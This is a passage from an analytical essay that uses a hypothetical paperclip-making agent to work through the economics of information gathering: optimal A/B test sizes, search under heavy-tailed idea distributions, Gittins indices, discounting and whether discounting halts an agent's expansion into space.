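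Moscarini and Smith contrast their result with a 1986 theorem by the statistician Enno Mammen. Mammen asked how much one more observation could help in the worst case, choosing the beliefs and payoffs separately for each *n*. That gain falls only about as fast as 1/*n*, because however many observations an agent has, some possible decision is still too close to make reliably. An agent with a fixed decision faces only one of these problems, but if the gap between its options is unknown, that problem may be a close one.

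Medical statisticians met this question when they asked how large a trial should be for a given number of patients. In 1963 Francis Anscombe discussed a patient-horizon model in a review of Peter Armitage's book on sequential medical trials. In this model, doctors compare two treatments as results come in, and decide when to stop the trial and give everyone else the treatment that looks better. Observations cost no money, and the only harm from learning is that some patients in the trial receive the worse treatment.

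The same problem arises in marketing when a company sends two versions of an email to a sample of its customers and then sends the more successful one to everybody else. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2019) gives an exact formula for the best sample size. It assumes that customers' responses to a version vary around that version's true average with standard deviation *s*, and that the true averages of different versions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. So *s* measures the noise, and σ measures how much the choice is likely to matter.

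Let N be the total number of customers and *n* the number who receive each version in the test. Someone who knew the better version in advance would earn on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more per customer than someone choosing at random. A company that tests and picks the winner gets part of this advantage, and gets it only for the N − 2*n* customers outside the test. Its expected gain over choosing at random is

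(N − 2*n*) × (σ/√π) / √(1 + *k*/*n*), where *k* = (*s*/σ)².

A larger *n* makes the right-hand part bigger, because the company chooses better, and makes N − 2*n* smaller. The total is greatest where the two effects balance, which happens when 4*n*² + 6*kn* − *k*N = 0. The positive solution is Feit and Berman's formula for the number of customers to test on each version:

*n*\* = √(N(*s*/σ)²/4 + (3(*s*/σ)²/4)²) − 3(*s*/σ)²/4.

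When N is large, the first term under the root is much larger than the others, and *n*\* is close to √N × *s*/(2σ). If the population grows a hundredfold, the best test size grows about tenfold. Stallard and colleagues found that the best size for a clinical trial also grows with the square root of the population.

Suppose that individual responses are ten times as variable as the true averages, so *s*/σ = 10. Feit and Berman's formulas then give:

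| Population (N) | Tested per option (*n*\*) | Share of the population tested | Chance of picking the worse option | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 431 | 8.6% | 14% | 82% |
| 1 million | 4,926 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 98% |
| 100 million | 49,925 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 99.8% |

The chance of picking the worse option falls far more slowly than it did for the two factory designs. After testing each option 4,926 times, the company still picks the worse one in about 1 case in 22. But it has collected 98% of what perfect information would have brought, because nearly all its mistakes are between options that are almost equally good.

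A rough calculation explains the square root. A test of *n* customers can reliably detect differences larger than about *s*/√*n*. The chance that the true difference is smaller than this shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and choosing wrongly then loses at most about *s*/√*n* per customer. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss per customer that falls as 1/*n*. Across a population of N customers, the expected loss is proportional to N/*n*, while the cost of the test is proportional to *n*. Their sum is smallest when *n* is proportional to √N.

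Smaller differences are worth detecting when the population is larger, because the company applies the answer to more customers. If one version earns a hundredth of a penny more per customer, finding that out is worth £1 to a company with 10,000 customers and £10,000 to a company with 100 million. In the table, the margin of error on the measured difference (its standard deviation) falls from about 0.68σ for the smallest population to 0.06σ for the largest.

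The square root arises because the company doesn't know the size of the gap, not because the test uses up customers. If it knew that one version was better by a certain fixed amount, but not which one, the chance of error would again fall exponentially, so the best test would grow only with the logarithm of N.

Feit and Berman fitted their model to 2,101 past website experiments, in which about 68% of visitors clicked on average and the rate typically varied by about three percentage points between versions of a page. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the best test shows each version to 2,284 people. It picks the worse page 10% of the time but still achieves about 91% of the possible gain. A conventional test, designed to detect a 2% improvement reliably, would need 18,468 people per version. It would pick the worse page only 3.6% of the time, but the site would get 476 fewer clicks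 because more visitors would see the worse page during the test.

The difference is even larger for online advertising, where sales vary enormously from one customer to another. With a million customers, Feit and Berman's formula gives a test size of 11,391 people per group, while the conventional method requires nearly 4.8 million, more than the total number of customers. In both cases the conventional method requires too much evidence because it treats all errors alike. An agent that cares about results should be much more willing to make small mistakes.

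The company could also send more visitors to the page that seems better as results come in. One such method, Thompson sampling, shows each page with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the better one. In the website example, it brings in 136 more clicks than the simple test, out of about 69,500. But its total loss compared with perfect information still grows in proportion to √N, like the simple test's.

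The square-root rule depends on the agent caring about small differences when enough of them add up. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, propose that doctors first decide on a difference, ε, too small to matter. The doctors then choose a trial large enough for the expected result to be within ε of the best treatment's, whatever the treatments' true effects. A smaller ε requires a larger trial, but once ε is fixed, the number of future patients doesn't affect the trial's size. One study of drugs for high blood pressure set the smallest difference that mattered at 15 percentage points in the share of patients whose pressure came under control. A paperclip maker has no fixed threshold. If it will make a trillion paperclips, an improvement of one part in a billion is worth having, so its ε shrinks as its stakes grow.

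The rule also assumes that the differences between options follow a bell curve, which makes huge differences extremely rare. Fat-tailed differences can lead to other answers. The rule leaves out the cost of setting up a test, too. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* weighs a trial's costs against its benefits for populations from 100 to 10 million, and finds that the best trial size is zero for populations under about 3,000. For those populations, doctors should rely on what they already believe, which in that example means approving the new treatment untested. Above that level, the best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the population. An agent whose stakes are rising might therefore do no research for a long time, then suddenly start a large study, and after that expand it more slowly than everything else it does.

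The logarithm and the square root both grow without limit, so for either kind of choice, no fixed amount of evidence is enough at every scale. With *s*/σ = 10 and a trillion uses for the answer, Feit and Berman's formula gives about five million tests of each option, more than ten thousand times as many as for a population of 10,000. The ten million tests of both options together take up 0.001% of the trillion uses. An agent that only ever chose among options it already had would therefore learn more as its stakes grew, while using a smaller share of its resources on learning.

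## Does the search for new technologies escape diminishing returns?

An agent choosing between two factory designs can at best pick the better one, but research can produce a third design that beats both. If better designs keep turning up, trying one more idea might stay worthwhile long after taking one more measurement has stopped being useful.

Suppose the paperclip maker can invent and test new machine designs, each of which reduces its final total by *c* paperclips. A design's quality is its output relative to a standard machine's, and the agent learns it only by testing. The agent then uses its best design everywhere. S is now the total number of paperclips it would make with a design of quality 1, so a design of quality 3 yields 3S. After trying *n* designs, the agent ends up with S times the quality of the best one, minus *cn*.

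All searches have diminishing returns in the sense that better designs become rarer, and they do so at the same rate in every field. The best of the first hundred designs is equally likely to be any of them, so the hundredth has a 1% chance of beating all the earlier ones. The thousandth has a 0.1% chance. But fields differ in how much each new best design improves on the last, and this determines how long the agent should keep searching.

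### The best of *n* ideas

The sums below are a made-up illustration and not a published result. They compare three assumptions about quality.

Suppose first that a design's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* designs then has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1), and the *n*th design raises that average by 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The agent should stop when S times this gain falls below *c*, which happens when *n* is about √(S/*c*).

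Now suppose that quality has no upper limit, and that the chance that a design's quality exceeds *x* is e^(−*x*), an exponential distribution with an average of 1. A new record beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. The *n*th design has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record, so it adds 1/*n* on average, and the agent should stop at *n* = S/*c*.

Finally, suppose that quality is at least 1 and that the chance of exceeding *x* is *x*^(−α). This is a Pareto distribution, and α is its tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier (or fatter) tail, in which outstanding designs are less rare. With α = 2, a new record is on average twice as good as the old one. For any α above 1, the best of many designs averages about Γ(1 − 1/α) × *n*^(1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. Another design is worth its cost until

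*n* ≈ [Γ(1 − 1/α) × S/(α*c*)]^(α/(α−1)).

The number of designs worth trying therefore grows as (S/*c*)^(α/(α−1)), or as the square of S/*c* when α = 2. If S is a million times *c*, the results are:

| Quality of designs | Designs worth trying | Average quality of the best | Share of the gross gain spent on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 999 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| Exponential, average 1 | 1 million | 14.4 | 6.9% |
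| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 785 billion | 1.57 million | 50% |

The agent stops when the last design adds just enough to cover its own cost, so the share of its gross gain spent on search equals the percentage by which the best design would improve if the agent tried 1% more designs. With uniform quality this share is 1/(*n* + 1), which soon becomes tiny. With exponential quality it is about 1/ln *n*, which tends to zero slowly. Even if S were a trillion times *c*, the agent would spend 3.5% of its gross gain on search. With Pareto quality the share stays at 1/α however large the stakes are.

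If the quality of new technologies is exponentially distributed, the amount of search grows in proportion to the stakes. This is much faster than under the square-root rule for fixed options, but search still takes a shrinking share of the gain. Only a Pareto tail both makes the amount of research very large and keeps its share of the gain from shrinking.

The Pareto result also requires the agent to borrow far more than it has. The search uses 785,000 times S, and the agent has nothing close to that until it finds the winning design. If it must instead split its existing resources between searching and building, and spends a fraction *r* on search, its output is proportional to (1 − *r*) × *r*^(1/α). Output is highest when *r* is 1/(α + 1), which is a third when α = 2. This fraction is less than half, but it still doesn't shrink as the agent grows.

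### When to stop, and what to combine

The agent doesn't have to fix *n* in advance. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best way to search when someone can examine options one at a time, at a cost, and go back to any of them later. Each untested option has a threshold, *z*, at which testing it would just break even. In the paperclip example, *z* is the quality for which

S × (average amount by which the design beats *z*, counting zero if it doesn't) = *c*.

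The searcher should always test the option with the highest threshold, and stop once its best find beats every remaining threshold. Only the chance of beating *z* matters, so a design that will probably fail but might be superb can be worth testing before a reliably good one.

If S is again a million times *c*, the threshold is 0.9986 for uniform quality, 13.8 for exponential quality and 1 million for Pareto quality with α = 2. The agent reaches it after an average of about 700, 1 million and 1 trillion tests, respectively. Searching one design at a time therefore changes these numbers slightly but not how they grow with the stakes.

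An agent that has stopped searching may start again if its stakes double, because its threshold rises and a design that was good enough may no longer be. Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses a model of this kind to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances. In an earlier working paper, Kortum suggests that people keep paying for breakthroughs because a patented invention, if it is a percentage improvement on existing techniques, becomes more valuable as the economy grows.

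This kind of growth depends heavily on the shape of the tail. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 2, doubling the quality of the best technique takes four times as many ideas in total, so technology can improve at a steady rate as long as the number of ideas tried grows at a steady rate. Under an exponential distribution, raising the best quality from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many ideas, and doubling it again to 40 multiplies that total by nearly 500 million. Kortum therefore argued that a Pareto distribution was essential.

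In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) shows that growth does not require a Pareto tail if ideas are combinations of earlier ideas. If each ingredient can be either included or left out, 30 ingredients allow about a billion recipes, and a 31st doubles the number. About 270 ingredients allow more recipes than there are atoms in the universe. If the qualities of the recipes are independent and follow the exponential distribution, doubling the number of recipes adds 0.69 to the quality of the best one. Each new ingredient therefore adds the same amount, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the quality of the best recipe also grows by roughly 2% a year.

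This would escape diminishing returns, but the agent has to find the best recipe. If each test uses up a millionth of S, the paperclip maker should test about a million recipes. Twenty ingredients already allow more than that, so a twenty-first adds nothing useful. More combinations help an agent that can rule out nearly all of them without a full test, for instance by calculation. They help less if similar recipes are about equally good, because a billion recipes may then offer far fewer than a billion independent chances of success.

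### Evidence from a search engine

The right assumption about tails is partly an empirical matter. Most research leaves poor records of the ideas that failed, but internet companies test thousands of changes on randomly chosen users and record all the results. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied such experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and asked whether a company with a limited number of users should test a few ideas thoroughly or many ideas roughly. In their model the gains from good ideas add up, because Bing can adopt every change that helps, whereas the paperclip maker uses only its best design.

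An early draft of the study, *A/B Testing* (2018), describes a sample of 1,505 experiments, of which the researchers analysed 1,466. All of them tested changes to how Bing ranks or displays results. The average experiment involved 19 million users and lasted 11 days. The main measure was the success rate, the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most changes did almost nothing. The standard deviation of the measured effects was 0.063%, but the largest gain was 1.525%, about 24 times the standard deviation. Bing's staff value a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

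A few huge results could also be flukes, so the researchers removed experiments that showed signs of technical faults. They then treated each measured effect as the sum of a true effect and random noise of known size, and looked for the distribution of true effects that fitted best. They estimated a tail exponent of 1.15 for the success rate. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a later estimate of 1.31, and mentions evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay too. At 1.31, ideas twice as good are only about two and a half times as rare. A marketing newsletter, *The inequality of A/B testing*, quotes a later draft of the Bing study in which the top 2% of ideas account for 74.8% of past gains.

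Many rough tests beat a few thorough ones if the tail exponent α is below 3. A test of *n* users reliably detects only effects above a threshold proportional to 1/√*n*. With a Pareto tail, the value of the ideas above this threshold is proportional to *n*^((α−1)/2). If α is 5, doubling the size of a small test makes it four times as valuable, so the company should concentrate its users on a few ideas. If α is 1.31, doubling the size makes the test only 11% more valuable, so the company should use the extra people to test another idea. A little information can therefore be very valuable when tails are fat enough, the opposite of what Radner and Stiglitz found under other assumptions.

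The estimates for Bing fall on the fat-tailed side of the threshold. A test with 1 million users would capture about 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that if Bing tested 20% more ideas of the same quality without using more people, its gains would rise by 18.5% (17% in the later draft). Bing may have had such ideas available, because preliminary checks in some areas rejected about 20% of new ideas before any user saw them, and in the area the researchers knew best, these checks seemed to be poor at predicting what would work.

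Testing many ideas can make sense even without a heavy tail. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted bell curves, which have thin tails, to the effects of ideas at Netflix, and still found that the company should run many more, smaller tests if running a test costs nothing. If the bell curve is centred below zero, there is an ideal number of users for each test. Once the company has enough ideas to divide all its users into groups of that size, further ideas add nothing until it gets more users. In the fat-tailed model, by contrast, the company should test every idea it has, however few users each one gets, if the tail exponent is below 3.

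Studying a single thin-tailed idea more closely has diminishing returns. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, imagine a firm with 1,000 branches and an idea that it expects to reduce revenue by 5%, give or take 5%. If a test in all the branches would cost 1% of revenue, the firm should test the idea in 110 of them. If testing becomes ten times cheaper, it should test in 430. The value of testing any one idea has an upper limit, so an agent whose stakes keep growing will eventually need other ideas to test.

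Azevedo and colleagues also looked at two measures of long-run use of Bing, which its engineers consider more important than the success rate. They estimated exponents of about 4 and 3.8 for these, on the thin side of the line, although experiments measure such effects much less precisely. So the same changes to the same product may have a heavy tail by one measure and a thin one by another. The paperclip maker should care about the tail for paperclips, which might look quite different from the tail for the speed of its machines. The researchers also warn against applying their results to newer products or to quite different fields, such as programmes against poverty.

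They also assumed that any additional ideas would be as good as the existing ones. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption may be wrong in a company. If engineers earn a bonus whenever the company launches one of their features, they may propose weak ones, because weak features sometimes pass a noisy test by luck. The paperclip maker avoids this problem if its research machines share its goal. But it will probably have tried its most promising ideas first, so its next million ideas may be worse than its last million.

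### Where a heavy tail must end

On the most optimistic reading of these results, an ambitious agent should search for new technologies more or less forever. If we apply Bing's exponent of 1.31 to the paperclip example and S is a million times *c*, the formula gives an optimum of about 2 × 10^27 designs. Testing them at a billion designs a second would take nearly 70 billion years.

No technology's gains can follow a Pareto tail indefinitely. If a paperclip needs a gram of steel, a tonne can make at most a million paperclips, so a factory that wastes a tenth of its steel can raise its output per tonne by at most 11%, whatever it invents. Bing's success rate can't exceed 100% either. Taken literally, the curve in the 2019 paper implies that roughly one idea in 2.4 million would at least double that rate, which is impossible if more than half of all searches already succeed.

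To see how much a physical limit would change the example, suppose that the quality of designs follows the Pareto distribution with α = 2, except that any design that would have exceeded 1,000 has a quality of exactly 1,000. The agent tests designs one at a time and follows Weitzman's rule.

| S/*c* | Average number of tests, no limit | Share of gross gain spent | Average number of tests, limit of 1,000 | Share of gross gain spent |
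|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 50% | 8,264 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 50% | 250,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 50% | 826,000 | 8% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 50% | 998,000 | 0.1% |

At low stakes the limit hardly matters, since the agent would stop long before reaching it. At high stakes the agent never needs more than about a million tests on average, because one design in a million reaches the limit. This holds even if the agent has the whole galaxy to fill with machines, so the share it spends on search falls almost to nothing. The limit restricts search more than in the uniform case, where the agent could always get a little closer to perfection and the number of tests kept growing with the square root of the stakes.

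The heavy tail is therefore a good guide for an agent whose technology is still far below what physics allows, but not for one near the limit. The agent may not be able to tell from past results which position it is in, because only about 14 of the first million designs it tests will set a new record. It can learn more by also studying the designs that came close, as the Bing researchers did when they estimated a tail from all their experiments. But 1,466 experiments provide little evidence about one-in-a-million ideas, so any estimate for those depends almost entirely on which curve the researchers chose to fit.

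An agent can also reach the limit of one technology and still have plenty to discover in another. When the paperclip maker no longer wastes any steel, better ways of bending wire are worth very little to it, but a better spacecraft could bring it the iron on other planets. Its incentive to keep searching depends on the most promising technology it has left. For an agent that has just left its home planet, that technology may still have a lot of room for improvement.

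## How do a longer horizon and less discounting change what is worth learning?

Research takes an agent's time and resources now but brings benefits later, so what the agent should investigate depends on how heavily it discounts the future.

### One trial of a long shot

Suppose the paperclip maker has a safe method that yields λ paperclips a period forever, where λ is less than 1. It hears of a new method that has a chance *p* of yielding 1 paperclip a period forever, and otherwise yields nothing. A one-period trial will show whether the new method works. It can't use the safe method during the trial, but it can go back to it afterwards.

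If the agent never runs the trial, its discounted total is λ/(1−δ). If it does, it has a chance *p* of getting 1/(1−δ). Otherwise it makes nothing for one period and then returns to the safe method, which is worth δλ/(1−δ). The two choices are equally good when

λ/(1−δ) = *p*/(1−δ) + (1−*p*)δλ/(1−δ),

and solving for λ gives

λ = *p*/(1 − δ(1−*p*)).

This is the largest safe income that the agent should interrupt to run the trial. An agent that cared only about the current period would interrupt an income of at most *p*. The third column below gives this largest income for a method with a 10% chance of working. The fourth gives the lowest chance of success that would justify a trial for an agent with a safe income of 0.5.

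| δ | Effective horizon | Safe income worth interrupting, *p* = 0.1 | Longest odds worth trying, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.92 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 1 in 1,001 |

A failed trial loses one period's income at any discount factor, while the gain from a success lasts as long as the agent cares about the future. A patient agent should therefore try long shots that an impatient one should skip. With a safe income of 0.5, an agent with an effective horizon of H periods should try anything with a chance of success better than 1 in H + 1.

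An agent with a longer horizon can be willing to try more methods and still spend a smaller share of its time on trials. Suppose it has a long list of new methods whose chances of working are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It starts with the likeliest and stops when one works or when the next is too unlikely to be worth trying. With an effective horizon of 10 periods it is willing to try up to 10 methods, and with a horizon of 1,000 it is willing to try up to 1,000. But one of the early methods usually works, so on average it tries only 2.9 methods with the shorter horizon and 7.5 with the longer one. Trials therefore take up 29% of the shorter horizon and 0.75% of the longer one.

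The share shrinks because the agent stops searching after its first success. Under a heavy tail, there would always be much better methods left to find, so the agent would have a reason to keep searching.

### The Gittins index

A single trial usually doesn't settle how good an option is. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes a standard version of the problem, in which an agent has several coins with unknown chances of landing heads. It flips one coin each period and wants as many heads as possible, counting later heads for less. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and each coin is an arm. Every flip brings a possible reward and some information about that arm.

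An agent can find the best choice without thinking through every possible future of all the arms together. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones showed that the agent can give each arm a score, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on δ and on what the agent knows about that arm. It should then always use the arm with the highest score. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) recounts that the problem had a reputation for being extremely hard until Gittins and Jones solved it.

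The index is the λ of the one-trial example, worked out for an arm that may take many trials to understand. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, calculates it by comparing the arm with a safe one that yields λ on every trial, and finding the λ at which starting with either arm is equally good. His program tries a value of λ, works backwards from a distant final period to calculate whether the uncertain arm is worth trying, and adjusts the value. The calculation is manageable because an agent that switches to the safe arm learns nothing more about the uncertain one, so it never has a reason to switch back.

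The table below is for an arm about which the agent knows nothing, so any success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The values for a discount factor of 0.75 come from a table Gittins published in 1979, reprinted in *Gittens Index* (2019). Those for 0.9 come from Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, and those for 0.99 come from Villar and colleagues.

| δ | Nothing known | After one failure | After two failures |
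|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

At δ = 0, the index equals the expected success rate, because information has no use to an agent that gives future rewards no weight. At δ = 0.99, the agent should prefer an untried arm to one known to succeed 86% of the time.

An agent may also have to choose between two uncertain arms. Suppose one drug has cured one patient out of three, and another has cured five out of eleven. If the agent began by treating every success rate as equally likely, it now expects success rates of 40% and 46%. In Weber's table for δ = 0.9, the first drug has an index of 0.5163 and the second 0.5156. The agent should therefore use the first drug, despite its lower expected success rate, because it has more to learn about it. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward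 process* proves that, when rewards follow a bell curve, more uncertainty about an arm never lowers its index.

*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) gives a simple approximation for very patient agents. If beliefs about an arm's quality follow a bell curve, the arm's Gittins index approaches the level that the arm has only a 1 − δ chance of exceeding, where δ is the discount factor. That level is 2.3 standard deviations above the average at δ = 0.99 and 3.1 at δ = 0.999, so extending the horizon tenfold adds less than one standard deviation. A patient agent should treat an untried option as if it were close to the best it could plausibly be, but with thin tails that isn't much better than average.

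The index assumes that using one arm reveals nothing about the others, so it leaves out important research that informs many options at once. For example, an agent that studies the chemistry of steel may learn something about every machine it could build.

### Stopping while still mistaken

Suppose the agent can choose between a safe arm that pays 0.48 and an untried arm that, unknown to the agent, succeeds 70% of the time. At δ = 0.75, the agent gives up on the untried arm if the first attempt fails (a 30% chance), because the arm's index falls to 0.43. At δ = 0.9 it gives up if the first two attempts fail (9%), and at δ = 0.99 if the first three fail (2.7%), when the index is 0.47. Other unlucky sequences also lead it to give up. Once it does, it uses the worse arm forever. This isn't a reasoning error, because given the results so far, another attempt had a lower expected value than the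 safe income.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, found that a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each of two prices may settle permanently on the less profitable price, even if it experiments in the best possible way. Easley and Kiefer (1988) and Aghion and co-authors (1991) extended the analysis to agents with a much wider range of actions.

A seller with a wide range of prices to choose from can keep charging the wrong one even without bad luck. For example, a seller might think there is a two-thirds chance that it will sell 6 − *x*/2 units a week at price *x*, and a one-third chance that it will sell 12 − 2*x*. On average it expects to sell 8 − *x*, so its expected revenue is highest at a price of 4. But at that price it sells 4 units a week on either assumption, so it never learns from its sales which is right. It earns 16 a week,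 when it could earn 18 by charging 6 in the first case or 3 in the second.

A patient seller can escape by charging 3 for a while. The expected revenue at that price is 15 a week, so the experiment loses 1 a week while it lasts and gains 2 a week afterwards. If sales are so noisy that the seller needs a year of them to tell the two cases apart, the experiment is worthwhile over a horizon of ten years but not over a few months.

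These permanent mistakes occur because the agent discounts the future, its evidence is noisy, and it learns about an option only by using it. A conclusive trial would remove the problem, as in the one-trial example. The problem would also disappear if the agent kept getting evidence about an abandoned option without using it, for instance by watching someone else use it. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists as a myth the claim that the Gittins rule always leads to incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai proved in 2000 that the rule can lead to incomplete learning when the agent discounts, but F. P. Kelly had proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version leads to complete learning.

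An agent that discounts only a little can still settle on the wrong arm. But Fudenberg and He (2026) prove in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* that, under a broad class of starting beliefs, its average loss tends to zero as δ approaches 1, whatever the truth is. Their proof compares the best policy with a crude one that tries every action many times and then sticks with whichever did best. For a patient agent, these trials take up a negligible part of the future, so the crude policy loses very little, and the best policy must do at least as well on average.

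That average is over everything the agent thinks possible, so it could hide large losses in a situation the agent thought unlikely. Most of Fudenberg and He's proof is spent ruling this out. The proof requires the agent to start out reasonably open-minded. If the agent gives positive probability to one exact success rate, it may choose a worse arm forever, however patient it is. Fudenberg and He also construct beliefs for a three-player game under which what an agent sees makes it less and less willing to try anything else, and patience doesn't fix this either.

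So an agent with a very long horizon should usually end up nearly as well off as if it had known the truth from the start, and the share of its time spent exploring should shrink toward zero as the horizon grows. Villar and colleagues point out that a rule can guarantee an average loss of zero in the long run only if it keeps trying every arm, including those that look bad, though it can do so more and more rarely. If the agent must fix the size of its test in advance, the square-root rule for clinical trials applies.

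Patience can also change what there is to learn. Fudenberg and He consider a seller whose customers can judge a product only by buying and using it. Impatient customers rarely experiment, which gives the seller little reason to make the product good. In an example where everyone has the same discount factor, the quality the seller chooses approaches zero as they become very impatient and ½ as they become very patient.

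### A risk of destruction

Suppose that each year, with probability *h*, something destroys the paperclip maker and all its factories. Output in year *t* counts only if the factories survive until then, so its weight is δ<sup>*t*</sup>(1−*h*)<sup>*t*</sup> instead of δ<sup>*t*</sup>. The agent should therefore act exactly like one that faces no risk and has a discount factor of δ(1−*h*).

An agent that values every year equally has δ = 1 and an effective horizon of 1/*h*, which is ten years if the yearly risk *h* is 10%. Like an agent with δ = 0.9 and no risk, it should then interrupt a safe income for the trial with a 10% chance of success only if that income is at most 0.53. When an agent both discounts and faces risk, the two effects nearly add up, so a discount factor of 0.99 and a risk of 1% a year give a horizon of about 50 years. A risk of 1% a year, from rivals for example, limits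 an agent's horizon to at most 100 years, however patient it is.

When the size of the risk is uncertain, the agent's horizon may be much longer than the average risk suggests. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, and thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Its expected lifetime is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505 years, whereas the average risk of about 5% would suggest only 20. In the one-trial example, it should interrupt a safe income as high as 0.98 to run the trial, compared with 0.69 for a horizon of 20 years. A modest chance of being safe can justify nearly as much patience as certainty of being safe, because almost all of the agent's expected output comes from the case where it is safe.

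All this assumes that progress toward the agent's goal stops once the agent is gone. If the factories kept running without the agent, a good design would remain useful, and the risk to the agent would shorten the horizon less.

### Agents whose patience changes

The agent with the uncertain risk becomes more patient the longer it survives. After 20 years, it should be 89% confident that the risk is the lower one. It planned for this change, so its later choices agree with what it would have wanted at the start. But because its patience changes, those choices no longer follow the Gittins rule exactly. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that every proof of the index theorem depends on an endless horizon and on weights that shrink by the same proportion each period.

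Other agents change how they weigh the same days as time passes. Suppose an agent gives today full weight and every later day half weight. On Monday it cares equally about Tuesday and Wednesday, but on Tuesday it cares twice as much about Tuesday as about Wednesday. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

An agent that values all future paperclips at half as much as today's may plan research and never do it. Suppose a study would lose it 6 paperclips on the day of the study and gain it 10 later. On Monday, the agent values studying that day at −6 + 5 = −1 and studying on Tuesday at half of 10 − 6, or +2. It therefore plans to study on Tuesday, but on Tuesday the same calculation leads it to put the study off again.

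The agent may even turn down free information. Suppose that running a machine too hot on Tuesday would make 10 extra paperclips, but the wear would reduce Wednesday's output by either 15 or 35, with equal probability. On Monday the agent can see that the loss would exceed the gain in either case. On Tuesday it will halve Wednesday's loss, so it will weigh a gain of 10 against an average loss of 12.5 and leave the machine alone. But if it learns that the loss is only 15, it will count that as 7.5 and run the machine. On Monday, then, it should refuse a free inspection that would reveal how bad the wear is. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti analysed this motive in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000).

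The theorem that free information never lowers the expected result doesn't cover this agent, because on Tuesday it won't use the information the way it wants to on Monday. If it could lock the machine on Monday, the inspection would do no harm. More generally, an agent that can rewrite itself could permanently fix its present weights, so that on Tuesday it still chooses according to Monday's plans. Bostrom and Omohundro were mostly concerned with highly capable agents, for which this is probably a minor exception. It matters more for people and for machines that can't commit themselves.

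### Does discounting ever stop expansion?

Bostrom argues in a footnote that discounting need not eventually stop an agent from expanding into space, because the agent discounts the resources spent on a later spacecraft by the same factor as the benefit. He is responding to the concern that expansion might stop being worthwhile after some date, because the weight the agent gives to future resources shrinks exponentially while its resources can grow only polynomially, for instance with the cube of time, since nothing travels faster than light.

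We can check this by supposing that a spacecraft launched in year *t* costs *c* then and brings in resources worth R after another L years. Seen from today, launching it is worth

δ<sup>*t*</sup>(δ<sup>L</sup>R − *c*).

Changing *t* changes the size of this number but not its sign. If the launch is worthwhile now, an identical launch in a hundred million years is worthwhile too. Bostrom is right, as long as L and the ratio of R to *c* stay the same. The formula also implies that an agent too impatient to launch the first spacecraft will never launch any, unless something else changes.

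Research can also meet these conditions. *Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) gives the example of a company that makes a profit of 10 a year and can spend five years' profits on research with a 50% chance of raising its yearly profit to 11. On average the research raises later profits by 5%, so it is worthwhile if 1.05δ⁵ > 1, where δ is the yearly discount factor. This requires δ above about 0.990, or an effective horizon of about 103 years. If the company could always spend another five years' profits on the same chance of another 10% increase, the calculation would be the same each time, so a company that started would never have a reason to stop.

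If the second project instead takes ten years of profits, it is worthwhile only when δ is above about 0.995, a horizon of about 205 years. A company with δ = 0.993 should do the first project but not the second. If each project takes twice as long as the last, a company with δ = 0.999 should attempt four projects, and one with δ = 0.9999, whose horizon is ten times as long, should attempt seven. Discounting does stop research here, because although it reduces later costs and later benefits by the same factor, the wait between them grows with each project.

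Whether the next discovery is worth making depends on how many years of the agent's income it takes. That number may rise or fall from one discovery to the next, whereas there is no reason for it to rise from one copy of a spacecraft to the next. A discovery that takes twice as much work as the last one is no harder to justify if the agent's income has doubled in the meantime and the extra income lets it finish just as quickly. But if income grows with the cube of time, it doubles between year 100 and about year 126, while doubling from its level in year 1,000 takes until about year 1,260. If each discovery took twice as much work as the last, the agent could keep making them, but at longer and longer intervals.

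## What share of its resources would a patient agent spend on research, and for how long?

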